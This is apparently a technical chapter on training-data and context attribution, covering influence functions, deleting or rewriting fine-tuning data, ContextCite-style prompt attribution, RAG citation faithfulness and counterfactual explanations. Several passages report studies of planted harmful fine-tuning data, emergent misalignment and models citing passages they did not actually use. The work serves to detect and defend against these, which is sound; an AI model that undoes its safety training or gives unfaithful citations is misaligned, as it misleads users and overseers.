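An influence score is a local prediction about giving an example, exactly as it stands, slightly more or less weight in training. A developer is usually more interested in the example's practical leverage, meaning how much deleting, repeating or rewriting it would change the model's behaviour. (The statistical leverage that explained the small chair's influence is a narrower idea.)

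The two can differ even when every calculation is exact. In the earlier example, the bank fits a line to three past decisions and refuses any applicant who scores above zero. An applicant with five missed payments scores 2. The table shows the applicant's new score if the bank deletes one record or reverses the decision in it.

| Customer | Record deleted | Decision reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, 1 missed payment | 1 | 1 |
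| Refused, 3 missed payments | 1.67 | 1 |
| Refused, 4 missed payments | 3 | 0 |

Deleting the customer with four missed payments strengthens the refusal, but changing that customer's decision to "approved" brings the applicant's score down to the cut-off. The effect of deletion depends on how well the line fits the recorded decision, whereas the size of the effect of changing the decision depends only on the numbers of missed payments. A ranking of examples that is correct for one kind of edit can therefore be misleading for another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found that even removal and reweighting ranked training examples differently when both effects were calculated accurately for an image classifier with a single best solution.

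A fair test of whether influential examples affect behaviour has to apply the same edit to random examples, because deleting or rewriting any few per cent of the data changes a model somewhat. It should also test both ends of the ranking separately. If deleting the most helpful examples and deleting the most harmful ones move the behaviour the same way, the sign of the score did not predict the direction of the change. The test needs several seeds because an example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025, *f-INE*). It should measure the finished model as well as intermediate checkpoints, since an early effect may fade as training continues.

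### Finding planted examples

The best-known negative result doesn't meet most of these conditions. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They scored the fine-tuning data with the gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf (a fast approximation of the influence function), and compared these methods with a simple measure of similarity between a model's internal representations.

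In one task, 20 of the 250 fine-tuning examples were answers to harmful requests. When the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, the gradient-based methods ranked one of those 20 first in 0.1 to 7.3% of cases for Llama 2 and 10 to 21% for Mistral. A random choice would be right 8% of the time. The similarity measure was right in 98% of cases for Llama 2 and 96% for Mistral. When half of the examples were harmful, the gradient-based methods were right in 82.5% to 95% of cases.

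The harmful examples did matter as a group. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on them raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.24% to 91%, while benign examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. But Li and colleagues assumed that the planted examples were individually the most influential and did not check this by removing them. If a few of the 20 are enough to undo the model's safety training, each may have little effect on its own. In another task, they expected the most influential examples to share the query's class, but the bank's three customers showed that this need not be true even when influence is exact.

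They did fine-tune models on only the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by the similarity measure gave better models on two of three datasets, and all methods did about equally well on the third. This test measures which examples are good to train on, which is closer to leverage, but they compared the results with training on the full dataset rather than on random subsets.

Li and colleagues give one convincing explanation for the poor results. When the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping constant, so the influence function ranks examples almost as the gradient dot product does. LiSSA and the dot product did give nearly identical results in most of the tests. Another explanation is weaker. Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, and Li and colleagues infer that influence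 functions may fail because they measure changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour. But the score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient, so it also depends on the direction of the change, and two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on the query.

### Deleting examples

*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) compared targeted deletion with random deletion. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and looked for behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained the model. This was generally no more effective than removing random examples,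 whether the ranking used EK-FAC, activations or another language model as a judge, although refusal was the main exception.

Training on coding problems alone also produced many of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant-like way of responding that the model had already learned, and that many different parts of the data can do this. If so, no small set of examples is responsible for the behaviours, and the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the scores.

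In a second experiment, the cause of the behaviour was known. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained risky financial advice. Training on such advice makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
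| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found many more risky examples than chance would, but removing them barely improved on removing examples at random. The method based on activations removed fewer risky examples but left only half as many harmful answers. Finding more of the planted data evidently doesn't guarantee a larger change in behaviour, although differences this size would need to be confirmed over several training runs.

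Deletion worked better on a fault that arose naturally. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies OLMo 2 7B, which learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this from preference data, pairs of responses in which one is marked as accepted and the other as rejected. Goodfire ranked 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses' activations matched the unwanted change in behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, more than the other methods compared, which included random removal and a gradient-based method. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%.

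### Rewriting examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 questions. They then took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking to delete, double or rewrite, and trained four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on the edited data.

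Deleting and reweighting examples are the edits that correspond most directly to what an influence score estimates. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that were not reliably larger than those of random edits and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

Rewriting was much more effective. Luo and colleagues kept each selected instruction and replaced its response with a refusal drawn from 80 templates. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

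| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most helpful rewritten | Most harmful rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing the responses with statements of willingness to answer reduced abstention, again by more than making the same edit to random examples did. The effects generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200.

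The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.841. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened refusal raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the first group to comply lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples to comply lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the first group to refuse raised the score slightly but made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

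This test is fairer than most because it includes matched random sets and covers both ends of the ranking and the whole course of training. Luo and colleagues fixed the order of the data, but they do not report repeating the influence-selected runs with other seeds. Without repeated runs, the small effects of deletion and doubling are hard to interpret. This matters less for rewriting, where the effect had the same direction in all four models.

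### Do these results vindicate the scores?

Part of the advantage comes from rewriting examples rather than deleting them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reports a similar contrast without using influence scores. After training on 10,000 prompts with answers from a newer Gemini model, Gemini 3 Flash often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers guessed that 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date were responsible. The doubt disappeared when they replaced those answers with another model's, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Replacement answers teach the model a different behaviour, whereas after deletion, similar examples remaining in the data can still teach the old one.

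Rewriting influential examples had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores did contribute something. They seem to be good at finding relevant instructions whose responses leave room for change. Examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions, as measured by a linear probe of the model's activations. But when Luo and colleagues chose examples by that probe alone, rewriting the responses to abstain had little effect, probably because many of them already abstained. Influence scores also outperformed TRAK, the gradient dot product and several other selectors on the one model where the researchers compared them all.

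That still doesn't confirm what a score predicts about the original example. Rewriting the examples at either end of the ranking to abstain increased abstention, and ranking examples by the absolute value of the score worked nearly as well. Rankings computed on the smallest model were also useful for the other three, which suggests that they partly reflect the data and not just how one model learned from it. The signs were less consistent across models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the examples at Gemma's harmful end were at the helpful end for another model, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

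A developer could reasonably use the scores to choose which responses to rewrite, but would be mistaken to tell a user that the original responses caused the model to abstain. The deletion and doubling experiments, which tested that claim most directly, gave little support for it.

### Replacing the output with a trait

One reason for disappointing scores may be that the loss on a single output is a poor measure of a behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a question about revenge with violent advice, but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The answer's loss is the sum of the losses on all its words, so a training text about legal procedure can get a high score without having made the model any more violent. Yu and colleagues traced a related problem to irrelevant words in the training document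 rather than in the model's answer.

Concept Influence replaces the query's loss with the model's activation along a direction $v$ that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. If $a(x_q)$ is the activation of one layer on the query, the estimated effect of removing example $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\!\left(v^\top a(x_q)\right)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A negative value means removal would weaken the trait. For the revenge query, the ordinary influence function gave most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave most weight to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times as large with Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because one method measures an activation and the other a loss.

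Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half made up of biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a language model rate the result for each trait. For "evil" in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on all the code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and training on only the most influential part gave about ten times that. This is good evidence that the selected examples affect the behaviour, since less data alone would not explain the increase. The reductions after removal are harder to judge because the paper describes no random removal for comparison. In Rosser and Lee's similar experiment, random removal alone cut harmful answers by a quarter.

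Much simpler methods often performed about as well. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 57 seconds with a "vector filter", which only measures each training example's activation along $v$. The filter sometimes failed on the arithmetic data, where the connection to evil is remote, but it gave the best result on real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Developers may therefore not need to estimate influence to filter training data.

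### Detecting wrong labels

Retraining takes so much computation that researchers often use an indirect test instead: searching for deliberately wrong labels, as Koh and Liang did with spam and Pruthi and colleagues with photographs. The usual score is self-influence, an example's estimated effect on its own loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Self-influence is computed without a query, so using it to find wrong labels doesn't test whether the method identifies the right examples for a particular output. It also grows with the square of the gradient's length, so it is especially high for the badly fitted examples that tend to rank first for many different queries. A method could find nearly every wrong label and still return the same few outliers as the explanation for every query.

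Self-influence can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose someone records the small chair's height as 100 cm instead of 60. The best line now slopes downwards, so it predicts that heavier chairs are shorter. Because this line passes within 1 cm of the false measurement, the small chair ranks only third out of four by self-influence, behind two correctly measured chairs that the line no longer fits.

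Detecting wrong labels is still useful because a person can inspect each flagged example and correct it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* reports that performance on this task depends considerably on which quantity the method measures, so a good result may be due more to a suitable choice of quantity than to an accurate estimate of influence. Goodfire's label-swapping experiment is stronger evidence because it included retraining. It shows that changing 30,000 suspect pairs together reduced one harmful behaviour, but not how much any single pair contributed.

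## Examples and passages in the model's context

Testing how text in a prompt influences a model's output takes only another run of the model, whereas testing the influence of training data requires retraining. A prompt may contain demonstrations of the task, earlier turns of a conversation, or passages that a search system found and added to the question. Many chatbots use such passages to answer questions about recent or private documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Rerunning the model without one of these instances shows the exact effect of deleting it, with no variation between training runs to obscure the result.

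### How ContextCite works

Deleting passages one at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out retraining, because interchangeable passages all score close to zero. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes random sets instead. It splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and keeps each one with probability one half. It then runs the model on the shortened prompt and records $p(v)$, the probability of the original response, where the vector $v$ has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted. After $n$ such runs it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

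$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{p(v^{(j)})}{1-p(v^{(j)})} - b - w^\top v^{(j)}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The method predicts log-odds because a linear model's predictions can go below 0 or above 1, which probabilities cannot. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k\log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

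ContextCite explains one statement in a longer response using the probability of that statement given everything before it, so it can miss a source. Suppose the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the passage with the birth date may hardly change the second sentence's probability.

### Redundant passages and known facts

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the minimum income for a loan, and two passages in the prompt give it. Another customer asks when the Bank of England was founded, and two passages give that answer too. The table shows the probability of the correct answer.

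| Passages in the prompt | Minimum income | Founding year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| First only | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Deleting one passage has the same small effect in both columns. Only the run with neither passage shows that the first answer depended on the pair and that the model could give the second without them. A linear fit to the four log-odds, without the penalty, gives the passages weights of 2.1 and 2.2 for the minimum income and 0.2 and 0.3 for the founding year. Deleting random sets of passages therefore distinguishes the two cases. The fit still describes the first case poorly, because it predicts a probability of about 0.73 with one passage when the actual figure is almost 0.90. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such errors when many sources repeat the same information, and suggest leaving a few deletions out of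 the fit and testing it on them.

The founding-year column shows that the model didn't need the passages, but it may have used them anyway. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. When either source would have been enough, models relied on the prompt in 87.1% of cases. The classifiers did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, so the figure is approximate. If it is roughly right, a passage can often contribute to an answer the model would have given without it.

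Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores reveal this overlap. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts and asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from those texts and three from texts the models had not been trained on. They adapted four attribution methods to distinguish the two kinds of passage. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

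They also found that each method ranked the passages differently before and after fine-tuning, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They treat this as a weakness of the methods, but an accurate measure of the effect of deleting a passage should change once the model has learned the passage's content.

### Faster methods

ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* presents a successor, AT2, that does most of its computation in advance. It uses attention weights, which a language model computes anyway and which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging them gives good attributions for some models and bad ones for others. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. It deletes random parts of 2,000 training prompts,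 32 times each, and chooses the head coefficients that best predict the effects of the deletions. AT2 needs these 64,000 runs only once per model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run, and the results are about as good as ContextCite's.

AT2 can also score sentences in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. This is useful when the final answer is short and most of the retrieved evidence influenced the answer through that reasoning.

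*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out effects by replacing the large model with a smaller one, or by using the smaller model to discard unpromising passages first. Neither AT2 nor AttriBoT guarantees its accuracy, but Liaw and colleagues prove such a guarantee for leave-one-out effects. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs to estimate every token's effect to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is, and they show that no algorithm of the same general kind can do fundamentally better. The proof applies Gunn's stability condition to the effects of partly suppressing tokens, and the condition seemed to hold for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The guarantee would not help with the minimum-income question, where even the exact leave-one-out effects are misleading.

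### Comparing methods

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS) over random deletions, or by how much the answer's log-probability falls when the top-ranked passages are deleted. Trinh and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on three datasets and three models. They note that each test favours methods that resemble it. With Qwen3-8B on the question-answering dataset TyDi QA, ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS than AttriBoT (0.96 against 0.94), because ContextCite fits a linear model to random deletions. But deleting AttriBoT's top passage lowered the log-probability by about 100, while deleting ContextCite's lowered it by 62.

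Tests of relevance can rank the methods differently again. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores individual tokens with a form of the Shapley value. It slightly outperformed ContextCite with 256 runs at finding the correct source sentences for questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.417 against 0.412. When Trinh and colleagues tested both methods on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, TokenShapley's LDS with Llama 3 8B was only 0.12, while ContextCite's was 0.87. The datasets differ, but a method can evidently be good at finding relevant sentences and bad at predicting the effects of deletion.

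Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, built prompts in which exactly two documents contained correct answers and the rest were distractors, so they knew which documents mattered. They measured how often a method scored a document with an answer above a distractor, where 0.5 is chance. With 24 documents and distractors from unrelated topics, BM25, a keyword search method, was almost perfect and leave-one-out deletion reached 0.83. With distractors on the same topic as the question, deletion still reached 0.82. With three documents, deletion reached 0.88 and BM25 fell to 0.44. A benchmark with unrelated distractors can therefore make a search engine look like a good attribution method.

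In a test with redundant documents, the top documents by leave-one-out deletion covered 79% of the correct answers, 14 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite, which uses random deletion, beat a random ranking by 10.5 points, so random deletion did not show its theoretical advantage in this test.

### Prompts with parts missing

Running the model on a shortened prompt shows exactly what it does with that prompt, but the prompt may be unlike anything the model normally receives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about where Charlie lives and also makes "he" refer to John, but the whole effect is attributed to the deleted sentence. ContextCite deletes about half of the sentences in every run, so this can happen often in connected prose.

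One alternative to deleting text is to keep it and block the model's attention to part of it, as AT2 does. Another is to substitute neutral text of the same length. When Liu and colleagues tried substitution, the advantage over a random ranking was 13.4 points, close to the result for deletion. This suggests that the scores weren't caused by later documents shifting position. The result is less reassuring for sentences within a document, which depend on each other more than separate documents do.

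All of these methods measure the probability of the original wording. If deleting a passage makes the model write "forty thousand pounds" instead of "£40,000", the probability of the original response may fall sharply even though the answer is the same. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. With Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by the TracLLM method alone recovered all of the accuracy that the full context had added. Deleting those three passages removed only 44% of that gain, so the remaining passages could partly replace them.

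### Demonstrations and earlier turns

A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, such as a past applicant's file followed by the bank's decision. The simplest way to measure its influence on one output is to delete it and measure how much the probability of that output changes. Researchers more often measure the change in accuracy over a set of test questions, which shows whether the demonstration is useful in general but doesn't explain a particular answer.

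Both effects depend on the other demonstrations in the prompt. An example of a refused applicant may add little to a prompt that already contains one, but a lot to a prompt that contains only approvals. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages a demonstration's contribution over different sets of other demonstrations, as the data Shapley value does for training examples.

A demonstration's effect also depends on its position in the prompt. A past refusal might raise the probability of "refuse" from 0.60 to 0.80 if it comes last, but only to 0.65 if it comes first. Deleting a demonstration also moves the ones after it. Eight demonstrations have 256 subsets but 109,601 possible ordered lists, so an average that takes order into account needs far more samples to cover them.

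*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. It measures the standard deviation of accuracy across orders for each set of demonstrations, and across sets for each order.

| Model | Across orders | Across sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 0.0362 | 0.0364 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.0184 | 0.0200 | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0119 | 0.0155 | 1.30 |
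| Llama 3 8B | 0.0277 | 0.0393 | 1.42 |

The paper interprets a ratio near 1 as equal importance, but this probably understates the effect of order. An order such as "third, first, second" arranges different examples in each set, so comparing sets in the same order also includes variation due to order. The ratio would be about 1 even if all sets were equally good on average. On this reading, the choice of examples added almost nothing for the DeepSeek model and mattered about as much as their order for Llama 3 8B. A demonstration's score in one fixed order may therefore reflect its position as much as its content.

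The context also includes earlier turns of a conversation, among them the model's own answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one question shifts its answer to the next. The experiment removed a single direction from the model's internal activations and left the text of the conversation intact, which avoids the unnatural prompts that deleting the first answer could create. This left at most 15% of the effect in each of 19 instruction-tuned models, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75%. But the removal also applied to the second question, so it doesn't separate what the first answer contributed from how the model used it later.

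### Citations written by the model

Many systems ask the language model itself to cite its sources. Most evaluations check whether the cited passage supports the statement, which can't establish whether the model used the passage. Automatic graders check support fairly well. In *CiteEval* (2025), ratings from a grader based on GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of individual statements.

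Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a citation could be correct but unfaithful if a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany based only on its training, then cites a passage that agrees.

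In one experiment, researchers took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, and added it to a different document. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was unrelated to the question, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show why such figures need a control. A model that has already cited a document for another statement will probably cite it again, with or without the added phrase. When they counted any citation of the altered document in their version of this test, the rates were 79 to 90% with the added phrase and 100% without it.

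Their main test avoids this problem by using retrieved passages that the model had not cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of the answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model then cited the cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. Three search agents, trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, were no more faithful.

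These results show that citations follow wording, but they are weaker evidence about which passage produced the answer. After the change, the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so the model could be citing it to literally follow an instruction to use the passages. The added words may also have made the answer more likely. Deleting the altered passage and measuring the answer's probability would test this directly.

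Experiments on a model's internal activations also suggest that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal activations from one run to the other. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Strengthening the components involved in citation restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The experiments used short factual questions, many of which the model could probably answer from memory, so the separation may be smaller for answers that need the document.

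Formatting can also affect citation. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reports that presenting the same words as a list instead of prose increased citation by 6.7 percentage points in a test on 113 documents.

Deletion can also reveal influence that the citations leave out. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents that support this. When each of the ten retrieved documents was removed in turn, one of the cited documents turned out to have little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. Passages about other American film-makers may have made "American" more likely. But a change in the citations alone also counted as influence, so the seven documents need not have affected the model's answer about nationality.

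Checking whether the most influential passages support an answer can also help catch mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest for its answer and asked it whether those sentences showed the answer to be correct. The model was considerably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones this way than with the whole context.

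## Counterfactual explanations: the definition of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

The definition of a counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 covers both deleting part of an input and changing a value in it. A language model can still run when someone deletes a passage from its prompt, but a loan model usually needs a figure for the applicant's income, so testing how a refusal depended on income means entering a different figure. In 2013, Martens and Provost had looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult", but their method did not extend easily to quantities like income.

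Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define a counterfactual explanation as one that states the score the model returned and the values of certain variables that led to it. It then gives altered values for those variables, and the score the model would have returned with them if every other variable had stayed the same. For the refused applicant, the explanation changes income from £30,000 to £45,000 and leaves age, debts and employment record as they are. An explanation can alter several variables at once, but ideally it changes their values as little as possible.

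### Closest possible worlds

The idea of a smallest change comes from philosophy. David Lewis opened his 1973 book on counterfactuals with "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Kment (2006) explains in *Counterfactuals and Explanation* that, under Lewis's theory, this sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in all the closest possible worlds where they have no tails.

"Closest" cannot simply mean most alike overall. Kment gives the example that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear catastrophe. Most people would accept this, yet a world in which the signal failed in the wire would be far more like ours than a devastated one. The right standard also varies with the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) repeats Quine's example of Caesar being in charge during the Korean War. If the topic is his brutality,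 he would have used the atom bomb; if it is his choice of weapons, perhaps catapults. Wachter and colleagues accept that philosophers have not agreed on a measure of closeness, and expect the right one to differ from case to case.

Wachter and colleagues differ from Lewis in two ways. Lewis starts with a change and asks what would result, whereas they start with the result someone wants and look for a change that produces it. Also, in Lewis's nearby worlds a change has its usual consequences, so pressing the button launches the missiles. For Wachter and colleagues, a "world" is only an altered set of inputs to the model, in which they hold every other variable constant. In life, a higher income would often come with a different job, but their hypothetical applicant keeps the old one.

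Their other source is Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition on knowledge: a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. Wachter and colleagues keep the form of this condition but let the belief depend on something other than its own truth. Suppose someone trusts a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn. The star sign then explains the trust, even though it has no bearing on whether the stranger is trustworthy. In the same way, an applicant's income can explain a refusal whether or not income affects repayment. The explanation covers only what the model's output depends on, not causes in the world.

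According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. This doesn't affect the definition, which only describes what a belief depends on, not whether it counts as knowledge.

### One alternative or all of them

An input may have several equally close counterfactuals. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) give an example with three yes-or-no variables. It could describe a bank that lends to anyone who has a guarantor, and to anyone who has both a permanent job and savings. An applicant with the job but neither savings nor a guarantor would be approved if they had either one, so the full set of closest changes is "savings or a guarantor". A typical counterfactual explanation gives only one of them. That explanation would be true, but an applicant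 told only about savings might not think to ask a relative to be a guarantor.

A complete list can be exponentially long, or infinite when variables are continuous. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose explanations that guarantee the new result for a whole region of inputs. In the example, a guarantor secures approval whatever happens to the applicant's job and savings, while savings secure it only if the applicant keeps the job. This improves on the 2017 definition, which holds every other variable fixed and so doesn't show which of them matter. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally changed no more variables than popular methods that return a single point.

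### Searching for the altered input

Training adjusts the parameters and keeps the data fixed. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues fix the parameters and adjust the input. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the altered one, $f(x')$ the model's score for it, $y'$ the target score and $d$ a measure of distance. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

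The first term penalises the gap between the score and the target, and the second penalises the distance between $x'$ and the original input. A larger $\lambda$ gives the first term more weight. In practice, the program solves for $x'$ with one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

Suppose the bank's score is income in units of £10,000, minus 4.5, and it approves applicants who score at least 0. With distance in the same units, the search for the applicant on £30,000 gives these answers:

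| $\lambda$ | Income in the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | £30,000 |
| 1 | £40,000 |
| 10 | £44,500 |
| 100 | £44,950 |

When $\lambda$ is small, the penalty for missing the target is so low that the best answer is to change nothing. As $\lambda$ grows, the answers approach £45,000 but always fall slightly short, and the bank would still refuse an applicant who earned £44,950. In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), Russell points out that a tight match needs a very large $\lambda$, which makes the search unstable. For linear models, he replaces the penalty with a strict requirement that the altered input reach the other side of the decision boundary.

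With a neural network, the search may also stop at a local optimum. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. Their method uses gradient descent, so the model's output has to change smoothly with its input, which rules out decision trees, for example. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes a later method, MACE, that works with any kind of model.

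### Measuring the distance

Adding up changes in income, age and debt requires a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable $k$ by its median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the data from their own median:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

If five customers earn £20,000, £24,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £8,000, so a rise of £8,000 counts as one unit. If the highest earner made £900,000 instead, the MAD would stay the same, while the standard deviation would grow more than tenfold.

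The L1 norm, the sum of absolute differences, tends to produce explanations that alter few variables. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points, and each unit of income adds 2 points while each unit of savings adds 1. Raising income alone takes 5 units, an L1 distance of 5. Raising income by 4 and savings by 2 also gives 10 points, but the L1 distance is 6, so the search changes only income. With squared distance, the search would change both, since $4^2+2^2=20$ is less than $5^2=25$. The first small change to any variable adds almost nothing to the squared distance, which favors spreading the change over many variables. Under the L1 norm every unit adds the same distance, so the total is smallest when only the variable that adds most to the score per unit changes.

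Counterfactual explanations that change few variables are easier to follow. In a test on a diabetes model with eight input variables, one woman's counterfactual changed only her insulin level, and another's changed her insulin and glucose levels.

### One law student

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school entrance test. Models trained on these data are known to be biased against black students. The network's predictions are scaled so that 0 is the average. The network predicted −0.77 for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28.0. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for this prediction to be 0.

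The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. The first searches treated this value as an ordinary number and returned meaningless results such as −0.3. Wachter and colleagues then ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the result closer to the original data point.

| Distance | Race unrestricted: grade average, test score, race | Race 0 or 1: grade average, test score, race |
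|---|---|---|
| Squared | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, white |
| Squared, normalised | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, white |
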